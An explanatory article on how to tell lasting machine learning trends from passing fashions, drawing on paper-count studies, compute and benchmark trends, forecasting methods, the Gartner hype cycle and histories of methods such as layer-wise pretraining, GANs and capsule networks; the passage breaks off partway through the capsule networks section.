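# Telling durable trends from passing fashions in machine learning progress

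## What counts as a trend, and what it means for one to last

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Claims about the field often describe trends, for example that researchers are moving to a new kind of model, that the computing power behind the largest systems grows fivefold a year, or that scores on some hard test have doubled since the spring. A trend here is a pattern over time that people expect to continue. Some have held for more than a decade, others disappeared within three years, and a few disappeared and came back long afterwards. Before asking how often trends last, and whether anyone could have picked out the lasting ones beforehand, we need to distinguish the several meanings of "trend" and "last".

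### Basic vocabulary

Nearly all these systems are neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by links of adjustable strength. Given a photograph, a network might output the word "cat". Training adjusts the strengths of the links, usually with backpropagation, an algorithm that works out how much each link contributed to an error and changes its strength slightly to reduce the error. A network's architecture specifies which units are connected and what each does with its inputs. Today's large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which processes each word in a passage using information taken directly from the other words around it.

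Language models go through two main stages of training. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, which Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a predictor on a very large body of data. Given "The capital of France is", the model learns to put a high probability on "Paris". The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and is rewarded for good attempts, such as code that passes its tests. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

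Loss is the average error of a model's predictions on data held back from training. For a language model, it is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, and raising that probability to one half would lower the loss to 0.69. Lower loss is better. This loss is also called log-perplexity. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects.

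Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that multiplies by *g* each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months. *Trends in AI*, a public dashboard of growth rates from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at 5× a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

### Three things that people call a trend

A method's popularity reflects what researchers choose to work on. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) count the papers under the label "large language models" at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and find 5 in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Popularity is weak evidence of merit, since it can reinforce itself. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) point out that the success of deep learning (the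 use of neural networks with many layers) owed a good deal to graphics chips developed for video games. Once those chips had made the method practical, it attracted investment, data and software that strengthened its lead.

Some regularities in measured quantities describe change over time. For example, the training compute of notable AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, mostly because budgets have risen. Other regularities relate one measured quantity to another, as scaling laws do when they give loss as a function of compute. If companies stopped raising their budgets, loss would fall more slowly from year to year, but the curve relating loss to compute might not change.

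Benchmark scores are the remaining kind, and they have a ceiling. MMLU accuracy rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the 90% or so that human experts reach, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and RAND's researchers checked. Scores must flatten as they near the ceiling, however fast the models keep improving. This is called saturation, and researchers usually respond by moving to a harder test. Joining the old series to the new one then requires a modelling choice. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Scores on the two tests appeared to differ by a constant amount on some mathematical scales, but not on the plain percentage scale.

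Different kinds of trend can also show different amounts of progress between the same two models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability scale and o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

### What can become of a trend

A trend can simply continue, as growth in training compute has since 2010. It can also break, meaning that its rate changes and stays changed, upward if progress speeds up and downward if it slows. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a candidate for an upward break in OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series, with loss falling by about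 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Less than a year of data follows the change, so it is early to call it lasting. The faster fall does count against the idea that pretraining had plateaued, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the same figures as evidence that it had not.

Growth in training compute may also slow. Training runs for leading language models have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense, and expects the longest ones to reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, so compute would then grow more slowly unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

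Whether a trend has broken depends on which measure and which company's models one examines. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On a fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 speed-up was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show a similar speed-up only in late 2025.

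Methods, as opposed to measured quantities, more often have one of three other outcomes. One is that a rival replaces them, though it is often easier to tell that a method has declined than to tell which rival replaced it. At the computer vision conference CVPR, the number of papers on neural radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs, peaked at 31 in 2023 and then declined, while the number on 3D Gaussian splatting, a newer technique for the same job, rose to about 38 by 2025. These numbers are small, and Khanbayov and Kurban link the decline to a different competitor, diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

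Absorption, when a method becomes so ordinary that authors stop naming it, is easy to mistake for failure. At ACL, the topic "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021 and then merged into "large language models", which are also pretrained.

A method can also fade and return. Researchers had worked out many of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1950s and 1980s, as Klinger and colleagues recount, but could not use them at scale until the 2010s, when the hardware, software and data had caught up. An observer in 1995 could reasonably have called those ideas passing fashions. Calling a method "faded" therefore describes only its history so far, since we can never be certain that it won't return.

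### One method, several verdicts

Suppose that a training technique called braiding appears in 2015. Both the technique and the figures are invented.

| Year | Papers naming braiding | All papers in the field | Share of papers | New models that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 2018 | 120 | 4,000 | 3% | 20% |
| 2021 | 120 | 8,000 | 1.5% | 70% |
| 2024 | 45 | 15,000 | 0.3% | 90% |

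Between 2015 and 2018, braiding grows rapidly on every measure. Between 2018 and 2021, the number of papers on it holds steady, its share of all papers halves, and its use more than triples. Someone who looks only at its share of papers from 2018 to 2024 finds a 90% fall and calls braiding a fad, even though nine in ten new models contain it by then. If a rival technique arrives in 2025 and takes over by 2027, even use, previously the most favourable measure, shows a decline when the window extends to 2027.

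Real records have the same problem. Klinger and colleagues studied papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post work before peer review, and found that topics typical of its "neural and evolutionary computing" category had lost ground since the 2010s, even as neural networks took over the field. Their explanation is that much of the new work on neural networks happened inside applied areas such as vision and language. In *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), "deep network training" is among the five topics that declined most between 2019–2021 and 2022–2024, but this is not good evidence that people had stopped training deep networks.

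A claim that a trend lasted is therefore incomplete without a measure, a start date and an end date. Ideally, researchers choose all three before looking at the outcome.

### Remembered winners and growing fields

Quick estimates of how often trends last are prone to survivorship bias. When people are asked for the big machine learning trends of the 2010s, they name the ones that are still around, so a survival rate calculated from their list will be close to 100% whatever the true rate is. Correcting this requires a base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome in a whole group of similar cases, so the list has to include the trends that failed.

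Signs that fit every past success can still be wrong about most of the topics they pick out. Khanbayov and Kurban looked at five topics that had surged, including transformers, diffusion models and large language models, and derived four early signs: the topic is recent, it is growing fast, it has appeared at several conferences, and it is not yet large. All five topics fit. They then applied the signs to all 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022. The signs picked out 71 topics, of which 19 (27%) had tripled by 2025. That is still better than the rate for the full list, where 30 of the 223 topics (13.5%) tripled. The 13.5% leaves out ideas that never reached ten papers, so it is not the survival rate of new ideas in general.

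Lists can also come from the literature instead of memory. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) used a statistical model of the wording of papers to extract 150 AI topics, then sorted them by how their popularity changed over time into groups of 45, 71 and 34. One group contains declining topics, which most accounts of the field don't treat separately.

The other mistake is to forget that the field is growing. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 2,445 papers at five major conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic whose share of papers stayed constant would have grown 8.1-fold. Papers on reinforcement learning rose 8.7-fold over the same years, from 138 to 1,202. Khanbayov and Kurban describe this as steady compounding growth, but reinforcement learning's share of all papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%.

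Their test for a surge, a tripling of papers since 2022, has the same problem. It depends on the growth of the field, although they say it avoids this. The five conferences together grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, so a topic that tripled by 2025 had raised its share by only about a third. *How Does Research Evolve?* also compares raw counts in its growth ratios, and it lists parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, as an emerging topic with a ratio of 1.96. Over the same two periods, the total at the five conferences rose 1.8-fold. If the collection behind the ratios grew at a similar pace, parsing's share barely rose.

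Dividing by the total can also mislead, because a topic's share can fall even when the number of papers on it does not. The same happens with shares by institution. The 15 companies most active in AI research contributed to almost 60% of AI papers on arXiv in the mid-2000s, about 25% between 2015 and 2019, and nearly 20% in early 2020. Klinger and colleagues attribute the latest drop to rapid growth elsewhere, with no fall in the companies' own output. A claim that a topic is rising or declining therefore needs both the count and the share.

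### Why forecasts of AI depend on this

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing most economically valuable work as well as people do. Sarma and colleagues divide the methods into expert surveys, prediction markets, models built on computing power, and direct extrapolation of measured trends. Survey respondents and market traders can use any kind of evidence, while the other two methods always extend a measured trend. A compute model estimates when the available computing power will pass some threshold, often an estimate of the brain's computation. Direct extrapolation extends the trend itself, which in their words "assumes continuity". The results change a lot when the trends do. According to Sarma and colleagues, newer trend data moves the central estimate of one influential compute model from about 2040 to about 2030.

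The choice of time window can matter as much as the choice of model fitted to the data. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this time horizon doubled every 7 months over the long run, but about every 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 11 and the faster rate by about 116.

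Forecasters know that a trend may not continue. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extended a trend in capability scores to October 2028 and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. It warned that the method ignores what drives the trend, and that progress could slow if compute grows more slowly or speed up if AI systems help with AI research. The interval covers uncertainty about where the trend leads if it continues, but not the larger uncertainty about whether it will continue.

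There is also little evidence linking one trend to another. To predict ability from training compute, a forecaster needs systems for which both are known, and the set Costa audited contained seven. Training compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026, and none of the 35 systems with openly available weights had a METR time horizon.

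## Counts of research papers and how topics rise and fall

Conference proceedings list every accepted paper, including those on ideas that later came to nothing. That makes them a better source of base rates than memories of the big trends. Researchers have used them to study how topics grow and whether the start of a surge can be predicted, but it is harder to learn from them which topics last.

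### Sudden rises and steady growth

Khanbayov and Kurban collected 80,814 papers from 2017 to 2025 at five conferences: ACL for language, CVPR for computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning in general. A program extracted keywords from the papers' titles and author-supplied keyword lists, and the researchers then merged closely related phrases under shared labels.

Two topics rose suddenly. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". That number reached 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, when it was nearly one paper in five. Diffusion models, almost absent before 2021, went from 128 papers in 2022 to 757 in 2023, 1,696 in 2024 and 2,101 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban call these jumps phase transitions, after the abrupt changes of state in physics. In their account, a topic stays marginal for years and then surges at several conferences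 within one to three years.

Reinforcement learning, the steadiest of the big topics, grew every year without a comparable jump. A guess in 2017 that it would keep its share of about 6% of papers would have been right eight years later. The same guess in 2022 about language models, the topic that grew most suddenly, would have been badly wrong by 2025; their share in 2022 was below 4%. Growth in reinforcement learning sped up in 2024 and 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that language models were the reason, since developers use reinforcement learning to improve the models' reasoning and to fit them to human preferences.

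The number of papers on a topic can keep rising while the topic's share of all papers falls. Diffusion models had more papers in 2025 than in any earlier year, but their share fell from 11.8% in 2024 to 10.6%. One year's drop is not enough to show a lasting decline.

Paper counts also depend heavily on the choice of keyword. The keyword "large language models" covers about 1,296 papers in 2025, roughly a third of the 3,720 with any keyword containing "language model". The keyword "reinforcement learning" covers about 595 papers, or about 1,202 including variants such as deep and multi-agent reinforcement learning.

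### An early-warning rule and its test

Could anyone have spotted the surges beforehand? Khanbayov and Kurban turned their four early signs into a rule with exact thresholds. It flags a topic if:

- it first reached three papers a year within the previous three years;
- its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years;
- it appeared at three or more of the five conferences;
- it had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

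They report setting these thresholds using only data from 2017 to 2021. They then applied the rule to their 223 topics as of 2022 and checked which ones reached three times their 2022 count in any year from 2023 to 2025.

| | Tripled | Did not triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

The rule's precision was 27%, meaning that 27% of the topics it flagged tripled, twice the base rate of 13.5%. It had flagged 19 of the 30 topics that tripled, a recall of 63%.

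The most useful number to calculate from the table is the likelihood ratio. The flag appears in 63.3% of topics that tripled (19/30) and 26.9% of topics that did not (52/193), and dividing the first share by the second gives a ratio of about 2.35. Multiplying the initial odds of tripling, 30:193 (about 1:6.4), by this ratio gives the odds for a flagged topic, 19:52 (about 1:2.7). For a topic without a flag, the chance of tripling drops to 11 in 152, or 7%.

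The ratio also applies to other starting points. A reader who gives a new technique a 5% chance of tripling should raise that to about 11% on learning that it meets all four conditions, and a reader who starts at 30% should move to about 50%. This is a real but modest gain in information, and nearly three in four flagged topics did not triple. The ratio is for the four conditions taken together, so fast growth alone may justify only a smaller adjustment.

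The 2.35 figure is rough. Only 30 topics tripled, and sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 3.4. That interval assumes that the topics are independent, which they probably aren't. In Khanbayov and Kurban's popularity ranking, "large language model" and "large language models" rank first and second, and "diffusion model" and "diffusion models" rank third and fifth. If the list of 223 topics also counts such pairs separately, a single surge could count as two successes.

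The test was also less blind than its dates suggest, because the choice of what to measure drew on later events, even if the thresholds came from 2017 to 2021. The five surges behind the conditions included 3D Gaussian splatting, which emerged at CVPR only in 2024, and large language models, which surged inside the test window. Khanbayov and Kurban concede that they tuned the criteria on these cases, and they present the rule as a screening tool, not a forecasting model.

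Applied to the 2025 data, the rule flags 126 topics to watch, which will provide a cleaner test. One is reasoning, which went from 47 papers to 216 in a year. Others are retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers (22 to 97), and state space models, an alternative to the transformer (11 to 42). At the old hit rate, about 34 of the 126 would triple by 2028. The new rate could easily be lower, because the old one came from a period when the whole field was growing very fast.

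### Tripling is not the same as lasting

Because the field itself was growing, a topic could triple its 2022 paper count with a smaller increase in share each year. A topic that peaked in 2023, when the field was 1.4 times its 2022 size, had to more than double its share to triple its count. By 2025, a share about a third larger than in 2022 was enough.

Khanbayov and Kurban name four flagged topics that fell short, but it would be a mistake to call all four passing fashions. Two of them, federated learning (training a shared model on data that stays on many separate devices) and causal inference, peaked at 2.5 times their 2022 counts. If those peaks came in 2025, both topics had gained about 10% in share. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell similar pairs of examples from dissimilar ones, reached 2.1 times its 2022 count, which would be a loss in share of about 7%. Only offline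 reinforcement learning, where a model learns from recorded attempts instead of making new ones, clearly lost ground. It reached 1.6 times its 2022 count, which would be a fall in share of roughly 30%.

Some of the successes also look smaller when measured by share of papers. To triple its share between 2022 and 2025, a topic needed 6.8 times as many papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, grew 4.4-fold and generative models 4.8-fold. Khanbayov and Kurban count both as surges that their rule missed, but neither would be a surge if the test required a tripling of share.

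The larger problem is that the test doesn't measure whether a topic lasted. A topic that tripled in 2023 and had vanished by 2025 would count as a success. Something similar happened with neural radiance fields, whose paper count at CVPR fell after 2023. The topic was one of the five surges the rule was based on, so it showed the same early signs as large language models. These signs help somewhat in finding topics that are about to grow, but there is no evidence here that they help predict which topics will last.

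One could test durability by taking topics that had already surged, say by 2019, and checking which still held at least half of their peak share in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban have published their labels and counts, so anyone could run this test.

### A forecast that deep learning would fade

In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Hao (2019) based a forecast on how word use had changed across every abstract in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv up to November 2018. Words tied to hand-written rules, such as "logic" and "constraint", had declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" had grown most. Hao identified three shifts: from rule-based systems to machine learning by the early 2000s, to neural networks from the early 2010s, and towards reinforcement learning in the years just before the article.

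The article then suggested that the era of deep learning might soon end. It argued that each decade had its own leading technique: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, saw no reason for the 2020s to be different.

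The predicted end of the deep learning era has not happened so far. Language models and diffusion models, the two topics that rose most abruptly at the five conferences, both run on deep neural networks. Anyone who followed only the topic labels could have missed this, because "large language models" had overtaken "deep learning" as a topic at ICLR by 2025. Hao's observation about reinforcement learning has held up better, at least in numbers of papers.

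The forecast that the leading technique would change again in the 2020s may have been unlucky rather than bad. The leading technique changed at all five changes of decade in the list. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This gives a probability of (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%, for another change in the 2020s. The remaining 14% chance of no change is not small, and the decade has three years left in which a change could still happen.

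But the evidence behind the 86% is weaker than it seems. The arXiv section goes back only to 1993, so its abstracts can't confirm the entries for earlier decades. Those entries rest on a retrospective summary, and such summaries tend to make history look neater than it was. Hao describes a "steady competition" between methods through the 1990s and 2000s, which is hard to reconcile with a list that names one dominant technique for each decade. A base rate built from five loosely defined cases can't support much confidence in either direction.

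### Decline and return in longer records

Neural networks appear twice in Hao's list, and their popularity also fell and recovered in larger collections. Schaefermeier, Stumme and Hanika (2020), in *Topic Space Trajectories*, sorted the abstracts of about 61,000 machine learning papers into 22 topics by which words tended to occur together. The two topics about neural networks were among the three largest in the late 1980s. Both then lost share while support vector machines were becoming popular as a more efficient alternative. Interest in neural networks at NeurIPS began to recover around 2010.

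Even the field's best-known recovery was partial. Schaefermeier and colleagues describe a return only for the topic about the structure of networks, with words such as "layer" and "deep", and not for the one closer to biology, with words such as "spike" and "synaptic". The trough between the mid-1990s and about 2010 lasted some fifteen years, so a study with a window of three, five or even ten years could have fallen entirely inside it and made the topic look dead.

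Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne (2022), in *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI*, found a similar pattern in 257,000 papers from 1990 to early 2022. They divided the years into seven periods, grouped topics that appeared together into themes, and measured each theme's centrality (how strongly it is linked to other themes) and density (how tightly its own topics are linked to one another). The machine learning theme, which includes neural networks, was high on both measures in 1990–94, low on both in 2005–09, and high on both again in 2020–22.

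A low score on both scales can mark a theme on its way out or one that has only just arrived, and Belfiore and colleagues note that only a comparison over time can tell these apart. In 2009, machine learning and the internet of things, which was about to take off, sat in the same corner of the chart. Labelling the first "declining" and the second "emerging" depended on knowing the neighbouring periods, which is discouraging for anyone who wants signs that work in advance.

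Themes that declined often did not return. Expert systems, programs built from specialists' hand-written rules, scored low in all seven periods. Reasoning and software agents were prominent until 2004, then disappeared. Robots recovered from a low point in 2005–09 but later dropped out. Some of these disappearances may be artificial, because the method yields only six to nine themes per period. Belfiore and colleagues attribute the absence of data mining after 2014 to the method. They also kept only themes that recurred in at least three consecutive periods, so a five-year fashion could not have entered the table.

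*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* uses the largest of these collections, 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021, and gives something closer to a base rate. Of its 150 topics, 30% rose in share, 47% stayed roughly stable and 23% declined. But these topics were all large enough to show up in three decades of text, so most brief fashions would not be among them.

Trends for the same topic sometimes differ between collections. Classification, or assigning examples to categories, is in the rising group of the 150 topics, while Schaefermeier and colleagues list a topic that combines classification with pattern mining among those that had recently declined. Genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by imitating natural selection, are stable in the first collection, but Belfiore and colleagues found them in decline by 2010–14. These differences arise partly because the collections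 cover different journals and conferences. In Schaefermeier and colleagues' data, some topics rise and fall every other year because one large conference, IJCAI, used to meet only in odd-numbered years.

A dominant topic can also reduce the shares of the others. The 150 topics became more equal in size until about 2012, then less equal as deep learning spread. Klinger and colleagues likewise found that the diversity of topics in AI research had stagnated.

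### The hype cycle

According to a popular theory, new technologies normally decline and then recover. The research firm Gartner has published a yearly Hype Cycle chart since 1995, in which technologies climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", sink into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rise gradually to productive use. If most technologies followed this path, a fall in interest would be a fairly good sign.

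The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of the charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Technologies on the first chart, from 1995, fared very differently. Object-oriented programming became so common that people stopped remarking on it, emergent computing dropped out of public view, and speech recognition, which had looked almost ready, took decades more. Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", a line David Gerard quotes in an essay critical of the model. Mullany attributes belief in the cycle to survivorship bias and to people unconsciously remembering old predictions as better than they were.

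Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found that the evidence did not match the firm's reports. However, *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 analysis by Kaivo-Oja in which most of 151 emerging technologies went through all five stages of the hype cycle before wide acceptance.

The disagreement may result from different ways of counting technologies that leave the chart. Gerard points out that some vanish from later editions without explanation, and others first appear partway along, as "smartphone" did on the upward slope in 2006 without ever having been at the peak. Leaving out the vanished technologies makes it seem that nearly everything recovers, but counting them all as failures overstates the number of failures, because some became commonplace.

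Howard Fosdick, whose 1992 article gave Gartner the idea for the hype cycle, observed that publicity peaks well before a technology is useful, and he wanted to help managers tell which technologies would survive. His observation doesn't imply that a disappointing technology will recover. Gartner's 2018 guide to the chart also allows for innovations that become obsolete before they reach productive use. The hype cycle therefore offers no dependable survival rate, and a drop in papers on an AI method is not by itself a reason to expect a comeback.

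### What paper counts miss

A paper counts once whether thousands of people build on it or nobody does. Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that one highly cited paper in a declining topic may matter more than many papers in a fashionable one. Their collection of papers also leaves out workshops, where new topics often start, so a topic may appear in it late.

Besides hardware and investment, researchers' incentives can make popularity reinforce itself. Klinger and colleagues also review economic models in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when society would gain from preserving alternatives.

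A falling count is also hard to interpret. A topic may shrink because the work is largely done. Schaefermeier and colleagues suggest that clustering and classification declined as topics because researchers had already explored them thoroughly and moved on to more specific problems. Work on a task can also continue under another name. Papers on neural machine translation at ACL peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022, but people still translate with neural networks, and much of that work is now labeled as research on large language models.

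Keyword counts mislead most when a method is absorbed into others, because they then hide methods that lasted. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, the multilayer perceptron, a plain network of stacked layers, was the leading topic of the early 1990s and is now in the declining group. Yet every layer of a standard transformer contains a small multilayer perceptron. The word "transformer" is following the same pattern. As a separate topic, it grew only modestly and unevenly at the five conferences, while over the same years papers on language models, nearly all of them built on transformers, multiplied more than tenfold.

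## Histories of individual methods that were replaced, absorbed or revived

Paper counts can show that a method rose or fell, but not why. The reasons are easier to find in the technical histories of individual methods, five of which follow. Layer-by-layer pretraining disappeared, but the idea behind it came to dominate the field. Diffusion models replaced generative adversarial networks in their main use, and capsule networks were never widely adopted. Reinforcement learning became central after years of doubt, and some released language models now combine state-space layers with the transformer's attention layers. A technique and the general idea behind it should be judged separately, because they often fared differently.

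### Layer-by-layer pretraining

Until the mid-2000s, deep neural networks usually performed no better than networks with one or two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), and often performed worse. According to *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, researchers seldom reported this because it was a negative result. A plausible cause was that training started from random connection weights and got stuck near poor solutions.

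Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, found a way to give training a better start:

1. Train one layer by itself to model the raw data, without labels. With images, it learns which patterns of pixels tend to occur together.
2. Freeze that layer and pass the data through it.
3. Train the next layer in the same way on the output, and continue upwards.
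4. Adjust all the layers together, a step called fine-tuning.

Their network misclassified 1.25% of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The best networks trained with backpropagation and not tailored to the task misclassified 1.5%, and a support vector machine misclassified 1.4%. The difference was only 15 to 25 digits, but the method showed that ordinary deep networks could be trained. *Representation Learning*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's 2016 textbook on deep learning, dates the field's revival to this discovery.

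Within about six years, most researchers no longer needed pretraining. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) used a simple unit called a rectifier, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged. Given large labelled datasets, deep networks of rectifiers reached their best results without any pretraining. A year later, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) trained a network with 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using similar units, fast code for graphics chips, and a new way to stop the network from memorising its examples.

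Layer-by-layer pretraining combined the idea that a deep network needs good starting values with the idea that it can learn something useful from unlabelled data before training on labels. Better units and more labelled data made special starting values unnecessary. Learning from unlabelled data still helped where labels were scarce, though unevenly. In predicting chemical activity, for example, pretraining slightly hurt performance on average but helped significantly on many individual tasks.

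*Representation Learning* describes unsupervised pretraining as largely abandoned by 2016, except in language processing. It remained in use there because the usual word encoding made every word equally distant from every other, so "cat" was no closer to "kitten" than to "carburettor". Unlabelled text was also plentiful, and a model could learn from billions of words once and then adapt to many tasks.

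The exception soon became standard practice. Google's BERT (2018) learned to fill in hidden words, an approach researchers call self-supervised learning because the text itself supplies the answers. Google trained all of BERT's layers together instead of one at a time. Many earlier methods gave each word a single fixed representation, but BERT's depend on context. *Natural Language Processing*, a textbook chapter on pretraining, uses the example of "bank", which BERT represents differently when someone goes there to deposit money than when someone goes there to sit down.

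Someone who called unsupervised pretraining a fad in 2013 would have been right about the layer-by-layer technique, which by 2026 is of only historical interest. But they would have been badly wrong about the underlying idea, because learning from unlabelled data is now usually the largest stage in training a language model.

### Generative adversarial networks

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks in 2014 as a way to produce realistic images. A generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into an image, and a discriminator *D* estimates the probability that an image is real. The two train against each other on one objective:

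min over *G*, max over *D*: E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

Here *x* is a real image and E denotes an average. The discriminator raises the total by distinguishing real images from fakes, and the generator lowers it by making fakes that the discriminator classifies as real.

Adversarial training was attractive because nobody had to specify what makes an image look right. Many earlier models minimised the average squared error over all pixels, which gives small objects almost no weight. *Representation Learning* describes a robot whose image model left out a ping-pong ball that its task depended on. A discriminator can penalise any pattern it can recognise, however few pixels the pattern covers.

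By the end of the 2010s, generative adversarial networks could produce convincing photographs of people who did not exist, but they were hard to train. A generator and a discriminator train against each other, and each one's target changes whenever the other improves, so no single error falls steadily. The generator can also end up producing only a few kinds of image that fool the discriminator.

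Diffusion models replace the contest between two adversarial networks with a single network that learns to predict the noise added to real images during training. In 2020 Ho and colleagues published the version that set off the surge of interest in these models. A year later Dhariwal and Nichol, at OpenAI, reported that diffusion models produced better images than adversarial networks on standard tests. The usual training objective is a plain squared error, the kind of measure that adversarial networks were supposed to improve on, but diffusion models apply it to the noise, at many noise levels.

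Adversarial training lost its place as a complete system but has survived as a component of others. The original Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, works on compressed images, and its developers trained the compressor partly with a discriminator, a learned critic used in place of a fixed error measure. Others have used discriminators to reduce the number of steps a diffusion model needs.

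Diffusion may be following the same course. Rieck, in *There Are Probably No Silver Bullets*, cites diffusion models as the latest machine learning paradigm to rise and fall, replaced by flow matching, which trains a network to carry noise towards an image along a chosen path. At the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, papers on flow matching rose from 1 in 2023 to 118 in 2025, still a small fraction of the number on diffusion, so Rieck's verdict was early, at least by paper counts. The two methods are also closely related, and even if flow matching took over, the idea of turning noise gradually into data would last.

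### Capsule networks

Convolutional networks, the standard tool for recognising images in the 2010s, slide small pattern detectors across a picture. Many then apply max-pooling, which keeps the strongest response in each neighbourhood and discards its exact position. That helps a network recognise a face anywhere in a photograph, but loses information about how the eyes, nose and mouth are arranged.

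Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, proposed to keep this information. A capsule is a small group of units whose output is a vector (a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow). The arrow's length gives the probability that some object or part is present, and its direction describes properties such as position, size and tilt. Capsules in one layer then "vote" on what the layer above should contain:

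1. Capsule *i* multiplies its output **u**ᵢ by a learned matrix to predict the output of each capsule *j* above it: **û**ⱼ|ᵢ = **W**ᵢⱼ**u**ᵢ.
2. Capsule *j* adds up the predictions, **s**ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ**û**ⱼ|ᵢ, and a "squashing" function shrinks the result to a vector **v**ⱼ of length below 1. The weights *c*ᵢⱼ start out equal, and for each capsule *i* they sum to 1.
3. Where a prediction agrees with the result, meaning that the scalar product **û**ⱼ|ᵢ · **v**ⱼ is large, the weight *c*ᵢⱼ goes up and capsule *i*'s other weights go down.
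4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, typically for three rounds in all.

If a nose capsule and a mouth capsule both predict a face at the same position and angle, their links to the face capsule strengthen. This was meant to form a tree of parts and wholes for each image.

The first results were good, and on MNIST the capsule network had 8.2 million parameters against 35.4 million for the convolutional network.

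| Test | Convolutional network | Capsule network |
|---|---|---|
| Error on single digits (MNIST) | 0.39% | 0.25% |
| Error on pairs of overlapping digits | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| Accuracy on digits with unfamiliar distortions | 66% | 79% |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues likened capsules to recurrent networks for speech recognition around 2000, which had good arguments in their favour but still needed many small improvements. Recurrent networks later overtook the established speech systems, so the comparison was reasonable at the time.

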